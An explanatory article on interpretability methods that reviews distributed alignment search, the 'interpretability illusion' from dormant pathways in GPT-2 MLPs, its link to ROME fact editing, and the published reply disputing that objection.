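The individual axes of the reserved subspace have no meaning of their own, because rotating them within the subspace leaves the patch unchanged. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) proves a more general result about blocks of coordinates that each stand for one variable. Any reversible change of coordinates within the blocks preserves every abstraction built on them, provided the alignment changes to match, but a change that truly mixes the blocks breaks at least one such abstraction.

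*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) interprets a perfect IIA for all variables as agreement under all possible interventions. In the 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues make the more careful claim that a perfect IIA means the algorithm faithfully explains how the network behaves under the interventions the researchers performed. An experiment on a sample of inputs can't establish more than that.

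### The first results

Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the hierarchical equality task, with random vectors as the objects, until it answered perfectly on objects it had never seen. They then used DAS to test the algorithm with two equality variables. In a first layer of 16 neurons, IIA was 0.88 with one dimension per variable, 0.97 with two and 1.00 with eight, when the two subspaces filled the layer. Guessing would give about 0.50. A search over groups of neighbouring neurons reached 0.60, and the neuron-based alignment closest to a learned rotation reached 0.73. In the third layer, DAS did little better than guessing, probably because the network had already combined the two variables.

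The reported scores are the best of three runs and come from the pairs used for training. Overfitting is still unlikely to explain them, because a rotation of 16 axes has only 120 free parameters and Geiger and colleagues trained it on 640,000 pairs.

They also tested an algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object and makes all the comparisons in the last step. It also solves the task, but its IIA stayed near 0.50. A second search, inside the subspace for "a = b", also failed to find the identity of a. The network had apparently computed the relation without keeping the objects' identities in that subspace.

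The same check gave a different result for BERT, which Geiger and colleagues had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another. The sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and a negation reversed the answer. DAS found a perfect alignment in layer 9 with an algorithm that has one variable for negation and one for whether the first word entails the second. But a further search inside the entailment subspace found a representation of a word's identity, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace evidently held the two words, and later layers could still work out the relation from them. Swapping both words swaps the relation, so even a perfect IIA did not show that the network had computed the relation by layer 9.

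### Boundless DAS and Alpaca

Later in 2023, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. Its states have 4096 coordinates, too many to try every value of k. Their extension, Boundless DAS, learns the size of each subspace along with the rotation. It gives coordinate m a weight for variable j:

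M_j(m) = σ((m − b_j)/β) × σ((b_{j+1} − m)/β)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the weight is close to 1 between the learned boundaries b_j and b_{j+1} and close to 0 outside them. A patch mixes base and source values in proportion to these weights. The temperature β controls how blurred the boundaries are. Gradient descent can move blurred boundaries gradually, and lowering β during training sharpens them. For evaluation, Wu and colleagues round every weight to 0 or 1.

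Alpaca had to answer yes if an amount of money lay between two stated prices and no otherwise, which it did correctly 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms:

| Variables in the algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower price, and whether it is below the upper price | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
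| The midpoint between the two prices | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The price range as a single unit | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The two algorithms that check the amount against a price clearly did better. In the successful alignments, each variable needed only 5–10% of the state's dimensions. An alignment learned for one price range reached an IIA of 0.95 on another. IIA was 0.83 both when irrelevant text was added before the question and when the answers were changed from "Yes" and "No" to "True" and "False". In the 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues put their results on such unfamiliar inputs at around 85%.

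An IIA of 0.90 can exceed the model's own accuracy because a patch sometimes corrects one of the model's mistakes. The simpler algorithm also scored higher than the one that checks both prices, so an algorithm that explains more does not necessarily get a higher IIA. The two algorithms are compatible because the simpler one is a coarser description of the other. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even an IIA of 100% might not identify the only correct abstraction, and that their search covers only algorithms they thought to test.

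### From a successful patch to a claim about use

A high IIA on new pairs shows that researchers can control the output through a subspace. They often draw the stronger conclusion that, on ordinary inputs, the network stores the variable in that subspace and later layers read it from there. Inferring this from a high IIA requires three assumptions.

The patched run must resemble a computation that the network performs on ordinary inputs. A patched state combines values from two inputs, and there may be no single input that produces the combination. The hand-built equality network meets this requirement, because its patched state (3, 0, 0, 0) also occurs when the input is (4, 1, 2, 2). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in larger networks, researchers often don't check whether the requirement is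 met, and some experiments multiply internal values by as much as 15. If the network never reaches such a state on ordinary inputs, its response may not reveal how it normally works.

The network itself must also pass this effect through the site in ordinary runs. In the earlier example with W = (3, 4), the states (2, 1) and (0.4, 2.2) differ in Z but both give an output of 10. Patching only the first coordinate from the second state into the first state gives (0.4, 1) and an output of 5.2. The patch depends on Z and changes the output, but without the patch, the network passes no effect of Z to the output. The placebo problem arises for networks because a researcher who looks only at the patched output could mistake an effect of the patch for part of the network's own computation.

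Finally, the search must have been constrained enough that it could have failed. A successful patch is informative if the researcher picked the direction in advance, because most directions would not have worked. DAS instead searches for a rotation that makes the patch work, and for Alpaca the rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries. Non-linear alignment maps would give the search even more freedom. Testing on new pairs rules out a rotation that only fits the training pairs, but not one that controls the output on every pair through a route the network does not normally use.

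Both 2023 studies tested this assumption on untrained networks, which have learned no algorithm for DAS to find. Geiger and colleagues could not raise IIA in small random networks, but they could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They were reassured that DAS cannot build new behaviour out of random structure, though the result also shows that DAS can exploit such structure if the network is large enough. In a randomly initialised version of LLaMA-7B, the model from which Alpaca was made, Wu and colleagues reached an IIA of up to 69%, about the same as the 66% from always giving the most common label. When the prompts were changed, the IIA of that alignment fell to 0%, while the alignments found in Alpaca kept working. These tests are better evidence of learned structure than the original IIA scores, but they do not establish that the patched states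 are ordinary ones or that the network itself passes the effect through the site.

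## The dormant-pathway objection to subspace patching

In November 2023, Makelov and colleagues used linear algebra, and then experiments on two GPT-2 models, to show how a learned direction can control a network's output even though the network does not use it in ordinary runs. They called this an interpretability illusion, and they called the normally inactive route to the output a dormant pathway. Atticus Geiger, who helped invent DAS and co-authored the 2024 reply, also became an author of the version of the paper published at the ICLR conference in 2024.

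### Disconnected and dormant directions

A patch along a direction v can change the output only if the base and source states differ along v and moving the state along v affects the output. If the states don't differ along v, the patch copies in a value that was already there. A direction that carries a variable the network uses has both properties, but a direction can also get each property from a different component.

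The value along a disconnected direction, like n in the earlier example with W = (3, 4), can vary sharply between inputs without affecting the output. In an MLP's hidden state, every direction in the nullspace of the down-projection W_out is disconnected. A direction is dormant if replacing its value with the one from another ordinary input hardly ever changes the output, although some more extreme value would.

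Let d be a disconnected direction and m a dormant one, perpendicular to each other and both of length one. Suppose the source and base states differ by δ along d and by nothing along m. Patching along d moves the state by δd, which has no effect on the output. Patching along m doesn't move the state at all. But consider a patch along the mixture v = (d + m)/√2. The two states differ along v by δ/√2, and all of that difference comes from d. The patch moves the state by the same amount along v:

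h_patched − h_base = (δ/√2) v = (δ/2) d + (δ/2) m

The first term has no effect on the network's output, but the second does. In an MLP, it changes the layer's output by (δ/2) W_out m, a contribution that neither input produces in an ordinary run. Because the patch both measures and moves the state along v, half of the difference along d becomes movement along m.

Patching has the largest effect when v mixes d and m equally. If v = d cos α + m sin α, the state moves by δ cos α sin α along m, which is greatest at 45 degrees. A direction closer to d captures more of the difference between the states, but a smaller share of the resulting movement is along m. The reverse is true of a direction closer to m. If DAS finds such a direction in a real network, its components along d and m should therefore be about equal in length.

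### A network with three hidden neurons

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the argument with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden neurons have values h = x·w₁, where w₁ = (1, 0, 1), and its output is w₂·h, where w₂ = (0, 2, 1). So h is always (x, 0, x). The first neuron holds x, but its output weight is 0, so it is disconnected. The second neuron has an output weight of 2 but is always 0, so it is dormant. The third neuron carries x to the output.

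Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. The states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and their components along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 are 1/√2 and 5/√2. The difference is 4/√2, so the patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0) to the base state. This gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

| What the patch copies from the source | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
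| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second neurons | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

After the patch along v, the third neuron still holds 1, and the second neuron supplies the other 4. More generally, for any two inputs x and x′, the patched state is ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x) and the output is x′. Interchange intervention accuracy would therefore be perfect for both v and the third neuron, and testing on new inputs could not distinguish them. Patching the first two neurons together has no effect, although v lies in the plane they span, because a difference in the first neuron stays there when each neuron's value is copied separately.

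Makelov and colleagues themselves point out a weakness in the example. The same hidden layer can be described in a rotated basis whose axes are v, (−1, 1, −2)/√6 and (−1, 1, 1)/√3. The state's component along v is x/√2 and the output weight for v is √2, so in this description v appears to be the variable that carries x straight to the output. The second axis is disconnected because its output weight is 0, and the third is dormant because the state's component along it is 0 on every input. Linear algebra alone gives no reason to prefer the original neurons to these axes. For a transformer, Makelov and colleagues rely on the boundaries between components. Attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work, and a rotation that made the misleading direction look natural would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream.

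### Name order in GPT-2 Small

The conference version states the claim as a testable prediction that some MLP hidden state in a trained transformer has a direction along which patching strongly shifts the output, and that the shift mostly disappears when the patch uses only the part of that direction in the rowspace of W_out. Makelov and colleagues looked for such a direction in the layer-8 MLP, using the indirect object identification task.

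They built prompts from 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places, and kept half of each for testing. They used two sentence templates for training and a third for testing. GPT-2 Small gave the right name on about 91% of the test prompts, with an average logit difference of 3.3. They then used DAS to learn one direction in the MLP's hidden state and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They trained each direction so that patching along it would make the model answer as though the two names were in the source prompt's order. In the test pairs, the base and source differed only in the order of the names, so a successful patch should reverse the model's answer.

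Their main measure is the fractional logit difference decrease, or FLDD. If L is the logit difference, then

FLDD = (L − L_patched)/L = 1 − L_patched/L

An FLDD of 0% means that the patch had no effect. At 100% the two names have equal logits, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit. A negative FLDD means that the patch increased the logit difference in favor of the original answer. For a prompt with the average logit difference of 3.3, an FLDD of 50% reduces the difference to 1.65, which lowers the odds for the correct name from about 27 to 1 to about 5 to 1.

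| What the patch copies | FLDD | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its rowspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its nullspace part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole MLP hidden state | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its rowspace part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its nullspace part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching along the learned MLP direction removes almost half of the logit difference. Patching only the direction's nullspace component has no effect, as the algebra guarantees, but removing that component from the direction reduces the effect to 13.5%. Patching the MLP's entire hidden state slightly helps the model give its original answer. The three-neuron network shows the same pattern, except that its full state also contained a working pathway.

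Other measurements agree. The nullspace part of the learned direction has a length of about 0.65 and the rowspace part about 0.75, close to the predicted equal shares. Activations for the two name orders differ much more along the nullspace part than along the rowspace part. Makelov and colleagues also measured the MLP's output along the direction to which the Name Movers' attention is most sensitive. In ordinary runs, this output hardly depends on the order of the names. After the patch, it depends strongly on the order, and in the opposite direction, so the patch makes the MLP send the Name Movers a signal that it does not normally send.

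A single direction might be too small to capture how the MLP represents name order. Makelov and colleagues therefore learned a 100-dimensional subspace in the MLP, which reached an FLDD of 62% and an IIA of 13%. They then split each of its 100 basis vectors into a nullspace part and a rowspace part and patched the 200-dimensional subspace that these parts span. This larger subspace contains the original one, but FLDD fell to 17% and IIA to 2%. As with the first two neurons of the small network, copying the two parts separately prevents a difference in one from moving the state along the other. The same procedure hardly changed FLDD in the residual stream, where it went from 190% to 200%.

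The MLP direction worked with names, objects, places and a template that DAS had not seen in training, which is evidence against overfitting. When Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on only two names, the directions did overfit, but the effects stayed small in layers far from the name-order signal. DAS can apparently produce a strong effect only where the layer has access to the signal and a later component can respond to what the patch adds.

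The low IIA of 4.2% is harder to dismiss. Several heads write and read the position signal, so Makelov and colleagues argue that a single component responsible for half of the logit difference would count as an important part of the circuit, even if it rarely changed the answer alone. Wu and colleagues repeated the measurement and got about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They take the 4% to mean that DAS found nothing in the MLP. Even if they are right, a researcher who relied on logit differences, as many circuit studies do, would have concluded that this MLP plays a large role.

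### Why the residual-stream direction passed

Makelov and colleagues concluded that the direction in the residual stream is faithful to the model's computation. To apply the same test there, they needed to know which directions later components ignore. They found no direction that all later components ignore, so they used the query matrices of the three Name Mover heads as a substitute. These matrices respond to a 192-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional stream. The learned direction had 91% of its length in this subspace, while a random direction would have about half. Patching only that part still gave an FLDD of 127.5%.

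They derived a second direction without DAS. For each prompt, they computed the gradient of the Name Movers' attention scores, which gives the change in the residual stream that would most strongly shift attention from one name to the other. They then averaged these gradients. The average had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the learned direction, compared with about 0.03 for random directions, and patching along it gave an FLDD of 111.5%. Both directions clearly separated the two name orders on ordinary prompts.

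The signal also came from the right components, the S-Inhibition heads. Of the heads and MLPs that Makelov and colleagues examined, only these heads varied their output along the learned direction with the order of the names. Patching the misleading direction in the layer-8 MLP makes the MLP write along roughly the same direction in the stream, so both patches affect the Name Movers in a similar way, but the MLP does not send that signal in ordinary runs.

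They argue more generally that the residual stream is a bottleneck. Whatever earlier components have computed at the last token must pass through the stream at that token, so no signal there can bypass the patch. An MLP is not a bottleneck, because the stream also carries information past it.

The case for the residual-stream direction is strong because independent tests agree on what writes the signal and what reads it. But most of those tests depended on the 2022 circuit study, which had identified the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers. Someone studying an untraced behaviour would not know which query matrices to use or which heads should write the signal. The substitute nullspace is also only approximate, because other heads, including the backup Name Movers, read from the same stream. Makelov and colleagues suggest that this is why the learned direction had a larger effect than the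 gradient direction, which they derived from the three Name Movers alone.

### An MLP with random weights

The 2022 study had not ruled out that the layer-8 MLP contributes to the task. Makelov and colleagues therefore ran a control with an untrained MLP, whose random weights and biases were scaled so that its outputs were as large as the real MLP's. Replacing the real MLP might have made the model produce nonsense, so they left it in place and ran the random MLP beside it on the same input. They used DAS to learn a direction in the random MLP's hidden state. For each patch, they computed how much the random MLP's output changed and added only that change to the real MLP's output.

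The patch in the random MLP lowered the logit difference even more than the one in the trained MLP, though Makelov and colleagues do not say by how much. In an unpatched run the random MLP contributes nothing to GPT-2 Small, so the model cannot have been using a variable stored there. DAS could still find a direction that works because the random layer receives the name-order signal from the residual stream, spreads it over its neurons, and has an output matrix that can write in the direction to which the Name Movers respond.

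This is the most convincing evidence for the objection because it does not depend on how one divides a direction into parts or on what one believes about the trained MLP. It shows that a patch can succeed in a layer at this depth even if the layer has learned nothing about the task. The model may still use the trained MLP, since a layer could contain both a direction of this kind and a variable that the model uses.

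### Changing facts in GPT-2 XL

The second experiment used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts that the model could recall, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. The pairs covered eight relations. For each pair, they learned a direction in an MLP's hidden state at the last token of the subject. Patching along this direction was meant to swap one fact for the other, for example by making the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". They repeated this in layers throughout the model.

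Patching along the learned directions often changed the answer. Patching only their rowspace parts removed the effect, and patching the whole hidden state hardly changed the difference between the two answers' logits. The difference between the two subjects' states had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the nullspace part of the learned direction and about 0.4 with the rowspace part.

These results are less informative than those on name order. Each direction was found using a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair, a design that Wu and colleagues reject. With one pair, DAS only has to find some difference between two states and connect it to one desired answer. The experiment still shows that an optimised patch can easily change a fact in a layer where patching the whole state has almost no effect, which may explain a puzzling result about editing.

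### Editing a fact where the model does not store it

ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022, edits a fact stored in a model by permanently altering the down-projection of one MLP. They used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model no longer predicts the answer, then restores the original states in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a state brings the answer back, the state presumably carries the fact, so it seems natural to edit the fact there.

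Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For each fact and layer, they compared the tracing effect with ROME's rewrite score, the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved. The rewrite score averaged 99% at layer 6, ROME's default, and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect explained only another 0.1%.

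Scores this close to the maximum left little variation for causal tracing to predict. But the high scores are puzzling, because ROME worked in layers where tracing showed little sign of the fact. Hase and colleagues also made the editing problem more like tracing by requiring the edit to restore the correct answer when the subject was noisy. Tracing then predicted success to some extent, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

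Makelov and colleagues explain the gap by comparing what edits and patches add to an MLP's output. ROME's rank-one edit adds the product of two vectors to the matrix W_out, giving W′ = W_out + abᵀ. For a hidden state h, this adds (b·h)a to the layer's output. A patch along v adds (v·h_source − v·h_base)W_out v. Both scale a fixed vector by a number taken from the hidden state. In the edit, b can therefore detect information about the subject that the original matrix discards, and a can be any vector that makes later layers produce the new answer.

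In the three-neuron network, for example, changing the output weights from (0, 2, 1) to (4, 2, 1) makes the answer 5 when x = 1, because the state (1, 0, 1) then gives 4 + 1 = 5. The edit works by connecting the first neuron, which had no effect before, so it would be wrong to infer that the original network read x from that neuron.

The correspondence is exact in one direction, from patches to edits. For any patch of a base state h_base along v, an edit with a = (v·h_source − v·h_base)W_out v and any b for which b·h_base = 1 produces the same MLP output at that token. The edit also affects every other token, but when Makelov and colleagues converted their fact patches into edits, the model's answers hardly differed from those under the patches.

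Converting ROME edits into patches is harder than the reverse, because v must have length one, which limits how much a patch can add. Dropping that restriction allows an intervention that replaces h with h − (v·h)v, with v chosen to imitate each edit as closely as possible. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, this intervention closely matched ROME. Removing the nullspace part of v reduced every rewrite score to below 0.001. Successful edits in these layers can therefore depend on information in the hidden state that the unedited matrix discards.

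ROME can still be a good editor, because the purpose of editing is to change the model and a new pathway is a legitimate way to do so. But a successful edit does not show that the model had stored the fact in the edited layer.

### Why such directions should be common

Makelov and colleagues found their examples on two tasks but expect similar directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. In their simplified circuit, an early component writes a two-valued feature C along a direction u of the residual stream, and a later component reads it. In every layer between them, the states for the two values of C are separable along u, and moving the state along u has the same effect on the output as changing C in the input. The name-order signal roughly fits this description. Published circuits often contain components that communicate across several layers, and most of the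 MLPs in between seem to play no significant part in the task.

Such an MLP must be able to write along u. If its down-projection W_out has full rank, there is a hidden direction m for which W_out m points along u. Makelov and colleagues examined these matrices in every layer of GPT-2 Small and found that nearly all of their singular values were well above zero, so the MLPs can write along almost any direction in the stream. The direction m should also be dormant, because an MLP that takes no part in the task does not normally write C along u.

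The hidden state must also contain a disconnected direction that varies with C. The MLP's input comes from the stream, which contains C, and the first matrix preserves this information because it too has full rank. The non-linear function that follows could destroy it, so Makelov and colleagues compared differences between states before this function with the same differences after it, projected onto the nullspace of W_out. In every layer except the first, dot products between the earlier differences explained about 80% or more of the variance in dot products between the later ones. They also proved that if such a transformation preserves these dot products exactly, up to a common scale, any two groups of states that are linearly separable before it remain so after it.

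In a more direct test, they added or subtracted a random direction in the residual stream and trained a classifier to tell from the MLP's hidden state which they had done. Accuracy was 99.6% when the vector was a tenth as long as the state, and still 83% when it was a thousandth as long. An MLP evidently passes most of what is in the stream into its hidden state, whether or not it uses that information.

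If a layer has both directions, their mixture should produce the effect. The experiments on GPT-2 Small support the claims about its matrices and hidden states well, but the argument establishes only that such a direction exists. The effect is proportional to δ, the difference between the two inputs along the disconnected direction, and a classifier can detect a difference much too small to change the output when patched. Experiments would have to show how often the effect is large enough to mislead a researcher. It is also an assumption that the MLP plays no part in the task. Makelov and colleagues concede that it could instead contain two genuine signals that cancel, though they doubt this would be true of every MLP between two communicating components. Wu and colleagues agree that such directions will be common.

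### Recommendations and larger models

Makelov and colleagues do not recommend giving up DAS, since it found the residual-stream direction as well as the misleading one. They advise researchers to run such searches at bottlenecks, especially in the residual stream, and to find out which components write to and read from a learned direction instead of relying on its effect on the output.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows the advice about the residual stream and adds another safeguard. Its method divides the state into subspaces that share as little information as possible, without rewarding them for changing the output. A subspace that mixes a disconnected direction with a dormant one would leave a closely related signal in the rest of the state, so the method should avoid it. The argument is plausible but applies only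 to methods that do not search for the largest effect.

The experiments behind the objection all used GPT-2 models. The name-order results, the random MLP results and the measurements of what hidden states preserve come from GPT-2 Small, while the factual-recall and ROME results come from GPT-2 XL. Wu and colleagues also used GPT-2 Small when they repeated the name-order measurements. The gap between tracing and editing also appeared in the larger GPT-J, but Makelov and colleagues tested their explanation for it only in GPT-2 XL.

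Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem in the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. They used probes to select the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads that best distinguished truthful from untruthful answers. Simple edits to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads had much less effect. Once they optimised the edits, the selected heads did about as well as fine-tuning across the whole model, but random sets of 16 heads often did just as well. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were as effective as the fine-tuning, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. The result extends the warning about optimised interventions to a much larger model, but Wang and Veitch did not test whether dormant directions are the cause.

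Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, come closer to the original experiment because they learned directions with DAS and compared them with whole-state patching. They studied fourteen models, including Llama-3.2-3B, and worked in the residual stream, where searches were supposed to be safer. Patching directions learned with DAS's usual training objective had a larger effect than patching the whole state at most of the sites they tested inside the networks, including some where whole-state patching had no significant effect. The advice to search in the residual stream may offer less protection than it seems to, partly because the stream at one token is a bottleneck only for that token. Later attention heads also read from other positions, so information can still get around the patch. Tanyel and Ayvaz did not repeat the nullspace test on an MLP's hidden state, and neither did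 Wang and Veitch.

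## The reply that these are discoveries and not illusions

Wu and colleagues published their reply in January 2024, two months after the paper it criticises. They accept that many networks will contain directions like the one in GPT-2 Small's layer-8 MLP, but they reject the word "illusion". If patching along a direction changes the output in a predictable way, they argue, researchers have learned something about how the network spreads information over its neurons, and a good method should find it. They also argue that the paper's test for illusions is faulty and its experiments are weak.

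The two groups overlapped. Geiger signed the reply and was also the third author of the conference version of the paper it criticizes, and the reply thanks Makelov, Lange and Nanda for comments on a draft. In the conference version, Makelov and colleagues kept the title, the word "illusion", the rowspace test and all the name-order results, but softened the framing. They had originally written that patching could create a variable instead of finding one the model uses. They now contrasted creating a variable with "robustly" finding one that the model uses in a wide range of contexts, and added that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. They moved the three-neuron network to an appendix and changed the output weight of its dormant neuron from 2 to −2, which does not affect the argument. They also removed from the main text a discussion of which parts of a network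 count as units, the issue on which the dispute depends.

### The rowspace test on three neurons

To test a direction v, Makelov and colleagues remove the part of v that lies in the nullspace, patch along the rest, and treat a large drop in the effect as a sign of an illusion. Wu and colleagues try this on the direction that everyone accepts in the three-neuron network. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), its output weights are (0, 2, 1), and its third neuron, h₃, carries x to the output. The direction of h₃ splits into a rowspace part and a nullspace part:

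(0, 0, 1) = (0, 0.4, 0.2) + (0, −0.4, 0.8)

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the two states differ by (4, 0, 4), and patching h₃ gives the desired output of 5. For the rowspace part, Wu and colleagues take the dot product of (4, 0, 4) with (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is 0.8, and add 0.8 times the same vector to the state. This raises the output by only 0.8, to 1.8. That is one fifth of the full effect, so the test seems to reject a good direction.

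The calculation applies the patching formula to a vector that is too short. The formula uses v twice, to measure the difference between the states and to move the base state, so it copies the source's value only if v has length one. The rowspace part here has a length of about 0.45, so the patch moves the state only 0.45² = 0.2 of the way. Makelov and colleagues define their test as patching along the subspace that the rowspace part spans. A subspace has no length, so the vector must first be rescaled to length one. The patch then adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the state, and the output is 5.

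| Direction | Output when patched | Rowspace part, not rescaled | Rowspace part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₃, or (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| The disputed direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Without rescaling, the disputed direction does better than the accepted one, but with rescaling both pass. The output is a single number, so the rowspace is a single line, and the rowspace part of every direction outside the nullspace lies on that line. Patching the line sets 2h₂ + h₃ to its value in the source run, which has the same effect on the output as replacing the whole hidden state.

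Wu and colleagues knew that the original code rescales the two parts, and they write in a footnote that this would make the illusory effect even larger. But when both parts are rescaled to length one, the actual gap between patching h₃ and patching its rescaled rowspace part falls from 3.2 to 0. Their formula for the size of the effect multiplies the states' difference along the nullspace part by the output weight of the rowspace part, and this product rises from 3.2 to 8. The formula assumes that the two parts add up to v, which is no longer true after rescaling.

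The example therefore does not show that the test rejects good directions. But the test also passes the direction that Makelov and colleagues built as their model of an illusion, so in a layer with only one output, passing is almost no evidence that a direction is good.

GPT-2 Small's MLP has a 768-dimensional rowspace, so different directions can have different rowspace parts, which makes the test informative. Scaling cannot explain the result either. The learned direction's rowspace part has a length of about 0.75, so without rescaling, the patch would have moved the state only about 56% as far. The patch was rescaled, and the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD) still fell from 46.7% to 13.5%.

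### Variation in the nullspace

A broader argument does not depend on this arithmetic. The states that a layer takes on real inputs form a limited set, which Wu and colleagues call the data-induced submanifold. In the three-neuron network it is the line through (1, 0, 1). Training has no reason to keep this set perpendicular to the nullspace of the next matrix, so a direction that describes real variation will usually have a nullspace part. Write Δ for the source state minus the base state, and W for the next matrix. A patch along v = v_null + v_row then changes the layer's output by

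(Δ·v_null + Δ·v_row) W v_row

The first term worries Makelov and colleagues because it turns a difference that doesn't affect the network's output into a change that does. But patching a single ordinary neuron also produces this term, and for h₃ it accounts for 3.2 of the 4 units. Wu and colleagues conclude that the term is a consequence of geometry and no cause for alarm.

The reply is right that a direction normally has a nullspace part, but the test allows this. Suppose two states differ only along v, so that Δ = tv. Patching along v changes the output by tWv. Patching along the rescaled rowspace part moves the state by tv_row and changes the output by tWv_row, which is the same amount because W maps v_null to zero. The direction therefore passes the test however much of it lies in the nullspace.

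More generally, the test keeps this fraction of the change in the layer's output:

(Δ·v_row) / (|v_row|² (Δ·v))

The fraction is 1 when the states differ only along v. It is 0 for a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction, because the states do not differ along the dormant part. Between these extremes, the test penalises a direction when the states also differ in some other way that offsets the change along v_row, which is a narrower objection than the one Wu and colleagues answer.

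They add that patches stay within the data-induced set by construction, which is true of whole-state patching but not of subspace patching. In the three-neuron network, patching along the disputed direction gives the state (3, 2, 1), and patching along the accepted direction, h₃, gives (1, 0, 5). No input produces either state, so leaving the set does not distinguish the two directions.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence that the rowspace part of the MLP direction is dormant. Makelov and colleagues had plotted how far ordinary states spread along each part and found that the two name orders differed much more along the nullspace part. Such plots show only correlations. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Huang and others, which tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL and found that neurons could correlate strongly with a concept while having little or no effect on tasks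 that used it.

The warning against inferring causes from correlations is sound in general, but it doesn't apply to how the plots are used here. The size of a patch is Δ·v, which equals Δ·v_null plus Δ·v_row, so measuring how far the states differ along each part gives the two terms of the patching formula directly. The plots are therefore good evidence about where the size of a particular patch comes from, though they would be weak evidence that the model uses a variable.

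### How much the patch changes

Makelov and colleagues measured an FLDD of 46.7% in the layer-8 MLP but an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of only 4.2%. Wu and colleagues compare that 4.2% with GPT-2 Small's 91.6% accuracy on the task and with the IIA of about 85% they had reached in Alpaca. They conclude that DAS found no relevant structure in the MLP.

They also distrust FLDD because it is a ratio. Suppose a model gives the correct name a probability of 0.505 and the other name 0.495, and a patch lowers the first probability to 0.5025. The logit difference halves, from about 0.02 to 0.01, so FLDD is 50%, yet the model behaves as it did before. A patch can bring FLDD arbitrarily close to 100% without changing any of the model's answers.

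The example is correct, but GPT-2 Small does not start close to a tie between the two names. At its average logit difference, an FLDD of 46.7% lowers the correct name's share of their combined probability from about 96% to about 85%. Some of the worry remains, because Makelov and colleagues average the ratio over prompts, and a prompt with a very small initial difference could strongly influence the average. Besides IIA, Wu and colleagues welcome measures that compare logits or whole probability distributions.

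Makelov and colleagues defend FLDD by arguing that several components share the position signal. If three components each removed almost half of the logit difference and their effects added up, the wrong name would have a clearly higher logit, even though none of them could change the answer alone.

The reply's own experiments are the best support for this defence. Wu and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction for name position from 200 pairs of prompts, then tested it on a sentence template not used in training. They repeated this at seven kinds of site in every layer, and then on the attention heads of layer 8, separately and in groups.

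| Site in layer 8, at the last token | IIA |
|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the layer | about 11% |
| Output of the attention heads together | about 48% |
| Residual stream leaving the layer | about 70% |
| MLP input | 0% |
| MLP hidden state | about 4% |
| MLP output | 0% |
| Any single attention head | 0% |
| Heads 6 and 10 together | under 20% |

The figures for the residual stream and the MLP's hidden state closely match those of Makelov and colleagues, so the two sides agree on the measurements. More surprisingly, heads 6 and 10 each score 0% alone, below the MLP's 4%. They are two of the four S-Inhibition heads, which the 2022 circuit study identified as the source of the signal. When Wu and colleagues trained DAS on all the heads but one, leaving out either of these two lowered IIA more than leaving out any other head.

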